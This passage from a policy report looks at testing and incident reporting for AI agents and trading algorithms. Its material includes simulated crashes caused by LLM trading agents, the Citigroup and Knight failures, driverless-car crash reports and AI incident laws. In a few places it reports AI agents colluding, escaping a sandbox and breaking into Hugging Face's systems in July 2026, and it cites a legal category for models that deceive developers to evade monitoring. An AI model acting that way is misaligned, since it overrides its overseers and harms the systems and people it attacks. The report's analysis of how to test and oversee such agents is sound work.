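| Shares that value traders buy per second for each dollar of discount | 80 | 160 |
| Shares sold per second in the past crash | 733 | 1,467 |
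| Fall in the past crash | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Fall if a new seller offers 400 shares a second | 5% | 2.5% |

Both markets reproduce the past crash, but their predictions for the next one differ by a factor of two. Better records of who sold in the past could rule out one of the markets, but no record shows how much buyers would have bought at prices the market never reached.

A new crash may also depend on something that did not exist during an earlier one. A simulation that perfectly matched the crash of May 2010 would have contained no price bands for individual stocks, so it could not have predicted the repeated halts of August 2015.

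AI traders are also hard to test on past events because they may remember them. Wang and Saxena gave a Google model the false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from a news agency's account in 2013. The model sold its shares in 28% of cases when the report included the president's name, and many of its other answers identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. A replay of the original event would have made the model look much safer than it was.

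*Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey of the field, treats these simulations as a way to generate hypotheses. This caution about prediction is justified, but a simulation can still show that a failure is possible and which limits might stop it.

### AI agents in shared markets and games

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, identifies three main ways groups of agents fail (summarised in *Agentic Microphysics*, 2026). In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In conflict, they pursue incompatible goals at the expense of the group. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

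Wang and Saxena studied a failure that is closer to a common-cause failure than to any of these. They first asked small models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google how they would trade a holding of 300 shares. After a fake headline about a regulator's investigation, the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case, nearly always the whole holding. In their simulated market, they then ran up to 800 agents that copied these decisions, repeating each setting 50 times.

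With 100 agents based on the DeepSeek model, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. This happened in 30% of runs with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. A test of one agent can reveal the tendency to sell, but only a test with many agents can show roughly how many it takes to cause such a crash. The figures apply to a thinly traded share, in which a sale worth $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. The agents also repeated stored decisions, so they could not respond to changes in the falling market that the original questions had not covered.

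The experiment also tested the limits that critics of required testing prefer. The price bands used on US exchanges did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the five-minute average price that sets the bands fell along with the market. A stop-loss, which automatically sells an agent's shares once losses reach 3%, did much worse. In 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half, because each automatic sale pushed other agents past their own threshold. Freezing new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall reduced the average crash with 400 agents from about 9.6% to 1.1%, but it also interrupted trading up to 2.4 times in an ordinary hour, depending on the model. Each of these limits looks reasonable for one agent, so anyone who relies on limits has reason to want joint tests too.

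*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied conflict. The researchers asked three models to write computer code for playing simple games, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. In the public goods game, for example, each player decides whether to pay into a fund, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players. The researchers then simulated 512 users who played in groups and tended to copy the model and instructions of users who had earned more. The table gives the players' total earnings after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

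| Game | What each agent decides | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Whether to pay into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | Whether to help prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | How much to take from a shared stock | 91% | 15% |

Part of this collapse comes from the rules of the games. A player who pays £1 into the public fund gets back 50p in a group of four but only about 3p in a group of 64, so selfishness pays better in large groups whoever is playing. Another result, which involved no copying, is better evidence about the models. When Google's model wrote strategies meant to benefit the group, groups of four managed the common resource well, but groups of 64 achieved only about half of the possible range. A developer who tested four copies would have missed this miscoordination. However, the agents could not communicate, so the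 games are a poor guide to agents that can.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built an artificial market in which up to 100 customer agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with 300 business agents, and paid for orders. With a perfect search tool, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers. However, customer agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. If many customers used such agents, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from offering better food or lower prices.

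A test with one customer and three offers would reveal this bias. A market is needed only to test its effect on competition. Bansal and colleagues also found that performance fell with "scale", by which they meant the number of search results shown to each customer agent. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They did not show that adding more agents has the same effect.

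More AI agents can even improve a market. In a simulation described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices moved closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models were worse than markets of people at settling on the price where supply meets demand. Both findings can be true, because a trader can be better than chance and still worse than a person. The result of a joint test therefore depends heavily on what testers compare the agents with.

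Evidence from outside markets also supports testing agents in groups. Earlier experiments summarised in *Agentic Microphysics* found that groups of agents can develop a shared bias that no member shows when tested alone. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on AI agents inside companies, reports that another team studied fifteen group risks, including conformity and undue deference to authority, and found that existing safeguards on individual agents did not prevent them.

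### Combinations, secrets and changing participants

Joint tests can therefore find real failures, but the number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of systems. 100 different systems form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99/2) and 161,700 groups of three (100 × 99 × 98/6). If each test took an hour and testers ran them one after another, the pairs would take about seven months and the groups of three more than 18 years. Testers can run many tests at once, but whenever one firm updates its system, the results for 99 pairs and 4,851 groups of three are out of date.

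Running all 100 systems together covers every pair and every group of three in a single test. But the test covers only one set of conditions, and two systems that conflict at busy times may never interact during that run. If something goes wrong, testers may have to repeat the run with fewer systems to find out which ones caused it. Testing random groups is a compromise. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, so testers need at least 110 groups to cover all 4,950 pairs.

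*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents and their surrounding infrastructure as they will be used, then letting the agents interact over many rounds. One company can do this with its own agents. When the agents belong to competitors, each company has to trust the organiser with a system it would rather keep secret. The Bank of England deals with this by publishing only combined results from its second exercise, according to AIMA, a trade body for investment managers. Companies could also keep their models on their own servers and connect them to a shared simulation. Rivals would then see what an agent does but not its code, although a skilled competitor could still learn a lot from watching it trade.

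The participants also keep changing. Hedge funds changed the Bank's picture of the government bond market within a year. New AI agents can join a marketplace in minutes, and their owners can replace the underlying model overnight. The results of a yearly joint test would soon be out of date, so organisers would need to keep the simulation running and add each important new version as it appears.

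### Who could be made responsible

The EU AI Act and the three American state laws place their testing and planning duties on individual developers, and none names an organiser for a joint test across companies. The best organiser depends on who can see and control the participants.

| Possible organiser | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a fleet or group of agents | Controls every copy | Cannot include other companies' systems |
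| Exchange or online marketplace | Can make a joint test a condition of access | Sees only its own platform, and may lose customers to a less demanding rival |
| Supplier of a widely used model | Can run thousands of copies | May not know what customers' agents are told to do |
| Regulator or central bank | Can question competitors and keep their secrets | Often lacks technical staff and access to the systems |

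A duty to test would be easiest to write for fleet owners, and it would cover cases like Waymo's overloaded operators. For trading, an exchange and a financial regulator could share the testing, because the exchange knows who its members are and the regulator can see activity on several exchanges. Agents that deal with one another across thousands of websites have no common operator. Their model suppliers come closest, since many of these agents run on a few companies' models, but a supplier would need information from its customers to build a realistic test.

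UK regulators could gain some power over those suppliers without a new AI law. The Treasury can designate companies that the financial system depends on as "critical third parties", which brings them under the regulators' oversight. Breeden confirmed that a supplier of AI services could qualify, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies.

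## What testing rules have achieved in algorithmic trading

Most rules requiring tests of AI models are too new to have a track record, but European trading firms have had to test their algorithms since January 2018. Regulators have checked how well firms comply and have investigated one enormous mistake in detail. It is much harder to tell whether the rules have made mistaken orders and sudden crashes rarer.

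### The European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), better known as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), contains the main duties. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. It covers investment firms whose programs decide details of an order such as its timing, price or size. Its testing duties don't apply to programs that only choose trades for people to carry out by hand.

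Before a firm uses a new algorithm or substantially updates an old one, it must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests on systems separate from the ones it trades with, and a person chosen by senior management must approve the release.

The firm must also run a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm reads the exchange's data properly and interacts as intended with the system that matches buyers and sellers. It must repeat this test when the exchange materially changes its systems. The American AI laws have no provision for new tests triggered by a change outside the firm.

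RTS 6 then requires a form of staged release. The firm sets limits in advance on how many securities the algorithm may trade, how many exchanges it may use, the positions it may build up, and the price, value and number of its orders. The European Commission wants firms to set these limits even for algorithms that have already worked well on another exchange.

Once a year the firm must assess its own compliance, and nobody from outside has to take part. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the firm's recent peak volume. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has any) check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

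RTS 6 also requires run-time limits, including the pre-trade controls and kill function described earlier. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The regulation therefore combines what supporters of required tests want with what their critics want, which makes the effects of each hard to separate.

### The American rules

The US Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which the SEC adopted in 2010, is much closer to what the critics prefer. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

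The rule does not require anyone to test an algorithm before release. A client could run an untested program through its broker as long as the program's orders passed through the broker's controls before reaching the exchange. But the controls themselves may not work, so they need testing. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for brokers, asks whether they test their controls and how they use the results to support the chief executive's certificate.

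FINRA has found the kinds of gaps that such tests should reveal. Some brokers left certain types of orders out of their price checks, and others set unreasonable capital limits for their trading desks, according to a later edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Knight Capital's price cap had a similar gap.

Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity"), a separate set of SEC rules from 2014, covers exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms. It does require these organizations to run tests, but on their own systems. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

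| | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Market Access Rule (US) | Regulation SCI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Exchanges, clearing houses, some large platforms |
| Tests before release | Required for each algorithm | Not required | The platform must have a testing method for its systems |
| Stress test | Yearly, at twice the recent peak | Not required | Periodic, at a level the platform chooses |
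| Pre-trade controls | Required | Required | Not required |
| Yearly review | Self-assessment, approved by senior managers | Review, certified by the chief executive | Review, reported to senior managers and the SEC |

Regulation SCI also requires platforms to test their backup arrangements with selected members at least once a year, and to coordinate these tests across the industry. This is a rare legal duty to test many firms together. But the firms only practise connecting to backup sites and trading there, so the tests do not show how their algorithms would react to one another in a falling market.

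### What the double-volume test can catch

For the stress test, a firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. If a firm's busiest period brought 10 million messages and its systems would fail at 15 million, testing at 20 million should reveal the weakness before it affects customers.

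The target is twice a firm's peak over the previous six months, so it becomes easier to meet after six quiet months. Suppose a firm handled 50 million messages at its peak in March and never more than 20 million from April onwards. A test in December would use 40 million, fewer than the firm had already handled that year. The article also does not specify whether firms should count messages by the second or by the day. A firm that doubled the messages from its busiest day and spread them evenly could miss a failure that only a short burst would cause. Twice the peak is also a modest margin compared with the tenfold rise in messages that Behnam cited from one US futures market in 2019.

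These are weaknesses in a test for overload. Such a test checks whether the system processes every message in time, so doubling the volume does little to expose a router that sends mistaken orders without being overloaded. Knight's router sent millions of orders in 45 minutes without stalling, so it would probably have passed, and it would have done less harm if it had had less capacity.

The test could have exposed Knight's fault by accident if the testers had used the eighth server and included an order with the reused flag. But RTS 6 requires firms to run stress tests without affecting their live systems, so many would use separate machines, which would not contain a mistake that a technician made on a live server.

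The double-volume test also covers a firm's controls and monitoring, so it might well have revealed the lag in the screen that Knight's staff relied on. A screen without that lag might have shortened the 45 minutes.

A similar failure happened at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2021, more than three years after RTS 6 took effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes the failure in its *Final Notice* (2024). In January 2021 the company had switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled checks on volume and price and a control against duplicate orders.

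Nobody noticed the problem for four months. Then a client's order set off a loop, and the router sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange, 1,066,493 in all, before staff cancelled the original order. The exchange spotted the problem before Citigroup, whose own monitors received no warning because the control that should have alerted them was switched off.

The router kept up this pace for half an hour, so a lack of capacity was evidently not the problem. A tester who sent the same order twice after the January change would have had a good chance of finding the fault. The repeated-execution throttle that RTS 6 also requires is a better protection against a loop than any volume test.

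### How well firms comply

The FCA's 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money is the best recent evidence on compliance in the UK. The regulator read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested data and met the firms. Most complied with the rules on conformance testing, and some ran many more tests than the exchange required. A few had poorly defined procedures and inadequate records.

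Firms also released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some reviewed past changes to find any they should have classified as material but had not. These reviews are a sensible check because the rule otherwise depends on each firm's judgement.

The quality of simulation testing varied much more between firms. Some firms replayed past periods of market stress, some invented scenarios, and some did both. The best firms quickly added new crises to their test data. But the simulations at some firms "lacked sophistication" or did not appear to cover many kinds of market. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the seller's tests.

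Compliance was better where the duty was more specific. A conformance test checks whether an algorithm works with the exchange's system, and the exchange can verify the result. The duty to check that an algorithm will not contribute to disorderly trading is far more relevant to failures at scale, but each firm decides what counts as a sufficient simulation.

The self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, but some firms had still left out parts of RTS 6, such as the rules on outsourcing. Ten firms are a small sample. The FCA also judged their procedures rather than counting the faults their tests had caught, and a firm with excellent procedures could still test for the wrong things.

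The joint exercise that ESMA coordinated among EU regulators in 2024 examined pre-trade controls, so its mixed findings concern limits rather than tests. ESMA's February 2026 briefing also covers testing and identifies a basic problem, which is that firms must test each trading strategy but RTS 6 does not define a strategy. A firm could count its trading in many products and exchanges as a single strategy and test it once, or claim to have thousands.

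ESMA also interprets part of the stress test leniently. It considers doubling the number of messages fairly simple, but testing the whole course of a trade, from creating the order to processing the completed trade, more complex. Firms therefore need only show "a reasonable level of assurance" that they could process twice their peak trading volume. This is realistic, but it lets firms approximate the part of the test that follows a trade from one system to the next, where Citigroup had most trouble.

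### Citigroup's mistaken order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at the same Citigroup company needed to sell $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that traders often used for this was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade by hand, and typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that this created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

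The trader then checked the total in one field on the screen. The data feed behind that field was down, so the system used a price of −1 for each unit and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks; the rest were soft blocks. The warning about the total value was near the bottom and, because market data was missing, showed only that the total could not be found. One broken feed had thus weakened two safeguards. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

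| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's intention | | $58 million |
| Trader's entry | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

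The algorithm that received the remaining orders was designed to spread its sales over the whole day. This prevented far greater damage, although it was not a safety measure. Even so, Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute for just under 14 minutes, and each minute's sales were nearly twice what the trader had meant to sell in total. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

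Two teams should have raised the alarm. One was on scheduled leave, and its replacements passed on none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which had all appeared within six seconds. Instead they phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the selling had stopped.

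The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 while looking at a different screen and took until 9:10 to cancel the orders, after several attempts, although RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders immediately. The rule on fast alerts also did little good, because the alerts arrived promptly but nobody connected them with the fall in prices.

In May 2024, two years after the event, the FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. Both amounts are after a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines were larger than the trading loss, so they help correct the problem that a firm bears only part of the harm it causes.

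### What the limits did, and what tests could have done

Blocks, rejections and suspensions stopped 94% of the mistaken order by value. A limit on the rate of messages triggered most of the suspensions, even though the mistake was in the order's size. This supports the critics' point that a limit can work whatever the cause of the problem.

But in London, Citigroup lacked the most useful limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, which would have stopped everything at entry. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the mistake. The American rule may not explain the difference, because New York may have had other reasons for the block and RTS 6 also requires limits on order value.

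Other limits were too loose. London had a hard cap of $2 billion on the order for each company's shares, but $444 billion spread over 349 companies averages about $1.3 billion each, so most orders fell below the cap. Citigroup lowered it to $250 million after the event. Another control was meant to suspend an order if the share price moved too far, but it suspended only eight. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed the new figure for two years.

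To make warnings harder to click away, as the trader did, ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends that traders be required to take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order details. A trader who had to re-enter the size might have noticed the wrong field, though people can also get used to retyping.

The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time and had never followed an order from entry through the trading system and router to the exchange. The regulator thought an end-to-end test could have identified the gaps. Its view is convincing because the company's other accidents in those years also happened where one system handed over to another. The last column of the table is an inference from the PRA's account.

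| Incident | What went wrong | Result | Test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | An exchange rejected a matching purchase and sale as too large; staff resent part of the purchase but not the sale | $2.7 million loss | Send an order above the exchange's limit |
| November 2020 | An update meant for clients' orders also put price limits on the company's own | Minor loss | Follow one of the company's own orders after the update |
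| May 2021 | Switching off some checks disabled others | More than a million mistaken orders | Send the same order twice |
| May 2022 | No hard limit on a basket's total value | $1.4 billion of mistaken sales | Enter an absurdly large basket |

None of these tests needs high volume or many competing algorithms. Speed and size made the last two incidents serious, but a few deliberately bad orders, sent through each system in turn, could have exposed the weaknesses. RTS 6 does not clearly require such a test. Its conformance test covers the connection to the exchange and its stress test covers volume, while its general duty to prevent unintended behaviour lets the firm choose the method.

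Defenders of the rules can fairly answer that Citigroup had not followed them. The PRA found that the company broke a PRA rule requiring trading systems to be "fully tested and properly monitored". Internal auditors had reported in 2020 that some required tests of algorithms were missing. In 2021 they found that the testing teams could not show that they had adequately tested material changes, or that their yearly tests had adequately covered the controls.

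However, these reports also show how slowly a testing duty can take effect. The PRA had criticised the company's controls repeatedly since 2018. In March 2021, at the PRA's request, the company assessed itself, found weaknesses on all 11 points the regulator had raised, and listed 59 improvements. The mistaken order came 13 months later, before the company had finished making them. It planned to complete the rest only by the end of 2025.

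### Have mistakes and crashes become rarer?

One bad case cannot show that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes they prevented. It would be better to compare how often such events happened before and after the rules took effect. But the largest events are so rare that this comparison would need many years of data, just as testing for rare faults needs many trials.

Suppose serious disruptions used to happen once every two years on average. If a new rule had no effect, there would still be a 14% chance of four years without a disruption, and a 5% chance of six. If the rule only halved the rate, its effect would be even harder to detect. Researchers would need roughly 70 years of data from before the rule and 70 from after it to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant fall.

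*Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson et al., 2013) reports 18,520 sudden falls and jumps in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each lasted less than a second and a half. The data end just before the Market Access Rule took effect, so they could serve as a baseline for a later count, but a lower count would not show which rule had caused the drop.

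US regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks in 2010, the Market Access Rule in 2011, price bands in 2013 and Regulation SCI from 2015. These rules overlapped, and trading itself changed over the same years. Small crashes might also have become rarer because fast traders had improved, or more common because trading had spread over more platforms.

The effect of testing rules is even harder to isolate in Europe. RTS 6 contains both the testing duties and the pre-trade controls, and both applied to the same firms from the same day, so no group of firms had to test without also needing the controls. New rules for exchanges and new minimum price steps for shares started that day too. Some firms must also have been testing for years before RTS 6 required it, because ESMA had issued guidelines on automated trading in 2012 and Germany had passed its own law in 2013.

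Even a count of mistaken orders is unreliable, because the public mostly hears of those that reach the market. If Citigroup's hard blocks had stopped the whole $444 billion instead of $248 billion, the public would probably not have heard of the error. Rules that require better monitoring and records may also reveal more mistakes, so the number of known mistakes could rise even if fewer occur.

This problem of visibility affects tests more than limits. A limit that blocks an order leaves a record, so investigators could trace what each of Citigroup's controls had stopped. But if a firm finds a fault in testing and fixes it before release, no incident occurs. Public accounts of trading accidents therefore contain many failures of testing and almost no successes, which makes testing look less effective than it is.

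Regulators could get better evidence from firms. ESMA already expects each firm to record how often its pre-trade controls are triggered, so that the firm can judge whether they work. If firms also recorded the faults they found in tests, and how serious each would have been in live trading, regulators could see what the tests contribute.

Regulators could also compare the ten firms in the FCA's review, which all had adequate pre-trade controls but differed widely in the quality of their simulations. If the firms with better simulations went on to have fewer incidents, that would be some evidence that testing itself helps, since the firms' limits were roughly comparable. Firms that simulate well may also be more careful in other ways, and ten firms are far too few to settle the question, but regulators could extend the comparison to every firm that must file a self-assessment on request.

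## Do incident reports reveal failures that tests missed?

Only real use can reveal the faults that testing missed, because only then does a system run at full scale, with every rare request, the actual load and all the other systems present. Firms' test records can show only the faults that testing caught. This is the strongest argument for requiring firms to report incidents. It should also appeal to critics of required tests, because firms can report a failure that nobody predicted.

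Pooled reports can also show a pattern that no single organization can see. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI model to read X-rays, and it misses one kind of fracture once in every 50,000 images. A hospital that reads 10,000 images a year would encounter the error about once in five years and would probably treat it as an isolated mistake. Across all 100 hospitals, the error would occur about 20 times a year. A pre-release test of 10,000 images would have had only an 18% chance of including at least one case.

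For reports to work in this way, four conditions must hold:

1. Somebody notices the failure.
2. The failure meets the legal definition of an incident.
3. The firm reports it truthfully.
4. Somebody who can act on the report reads it in time.

Because the losses multiply, if half the cases drop out at each step, only one in sixteen gets through, and the 20 overlooked fractures lead to about one useful report a year. Reporting can still reveal a failure that keeps recurring, since more cases will follow, but it is much less useful against a failure that does enormous damage the first time.

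### Crash reports from driverless cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for automated vehicles since June 2021. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 covers driverless cars and, for more serious crashes, cars with advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment.

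The order helped reveal a fault in Waymo's cars. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after crash reports and other accounts described the cars hitting gates, chains and similar obstacles that a competent driver would avoid. Waymo eventually counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. It formally recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025, after it had already updated the software.

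These sixteen low-speed collisions occurred while the fleet drove tens of millions of miles, so a modest road test would probably have missed the fault. The order helped mainly by giving the reports to a regulator that could ask questions. Pooling reports across companies did not expose the fault, because Waymo owned every car and could have counted the collisions itself.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one in most cases. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle had to be towed, or a minor driverless crash with property damage below $1,000. The change reduces paperwork for minor damage, but hitting a chain can also cause less than $1,000 in damage, and minor collisions of that kind revealed the fault in Waymo's vehicles.

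Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA therefore warns against using the reports to rank companies. The reports also don't include the number of miles driven, so the count may rise only because more cars are on the road.

The order requires companies to report only crashes, so it misses other failures. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found from cameras on its buses that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo did not have to report these cases under the order because the cars had not hit any children. It recalled its software that December. The order would also have missed most of the cars that stood at dark intersections in San Francisco the same month, because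 blocking an ambulance without hitting it does not count as a crash.

### What Cruise left out

A company can report a crash on time and still leave out important details, as Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

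The detail missing from the first reports revealed a fault in the software. Even a careful human driver might have hit someone thrown into the road, but the car pulled over because its software had misread the collision as a side impact, and every car in the fleet ran that software. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. A regulator that had read only the first reports would have had little reason to ask for the recall.

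In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. By then California had suspended its driverless permits, which cost it far more than the fines. This suggests that regulators who require incident reports also need a second source of information, such as the car's own video, because the company writing the report has the most to lose from it.

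### Recalls and adverse events in medicine

Medical devices offer a longer record. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so many faults surfaced early in use.

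Recalled devices had more often than other devices reached the market without a published study of how well they work on patients. Most AI devices enter the US market because they resemble an earlier product, a route that generally does not require a new trial. If a trial would have found these faults, the recalls support more testing before release as well as reporting afterwards.

Company size may explain part of the link. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may have worse faults, but large companies probably also sell to more hospitals and have more staff to investigate complaints. A device that few doctors use is unlikely to be recalled, even if it has serious faults.

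The FDA's database of adverse events, which collects individual reports of harm and malfunction, has larger gaps. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for AI devices from 2010 to 2023, nearly all of them about fewer than five devices. The hundreds of other devices may have been safe, or nobody may have recognised their errors. If a doctor accepts a wrong reading from an AI model, the patient's record will probably show a missed diagnosis without mentioning the software.

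The rules behind this database require US manufacturers to report a malfunction even if it harmed nobody, provided it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days. This requirement is useful because it makes many near misses reportable, which the American laws on AI models mostly fail to do.

### What counts as an incident in AI law

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three use the same definition. According to the text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an incident must fall into at least one of four categories:

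- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception category does not require harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", since developers should be free to test for it.

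Press summaries of this definition can mislead. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim omits the deception category. The second goes beyond the law's text, because a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception.

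The European rules for high-risk systems use a broader definition. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms. The table compares this definition with those in California and New York, using the AI Act text from the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
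|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier models | Frontier models | High-risk systems |
| Reportable events | Three kinds of actual harm, and deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment |
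| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has reason to believe so | The provider or user becomes aware of the incident |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

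New York's deadline is shorter, but its starting point may matter more. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it finishes investigating whether the event meets the definition. In New York, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. But New York's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it does not.

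Under these definitions, a single death caused by the medical chatbot that confuses two drug names would be a serious incident in Europe if the chatbot counted as a high-risk system, but it would not normally be a critical safety incident in California. However, the European duty will have little practical effect before December 2027.

In Europe, providers of the largest general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

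### What happens to a report

The incident report form that California and New York require covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer does not have to state the cause, the number of systems involved, or which tests the model had passed. A regulator could therefore read these reports without learning whether better testing would have prevented any of the incidents.

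Other developers will learn even less, because the reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws and each state will publish only an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. California's summaries begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, and it keeps attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. But if two companies' agents share a fault, the second company might not read about it until a year after the first reported it, and then in terms too general to act on. Both states may pass reports to other government bodies in the meantime.

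Article 73 requires more follow-up on each report. After filing, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately. These duties should at least ensure that someone reads each report, unlike the 97 e-mails that Knight Capital's staff ignored.

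AI agents can act so quickly that even a prompt incident report can only warn others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A same-day report might have helped other companies look for the same kind of attack.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July 2026 attack?

On 10 August, an official from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

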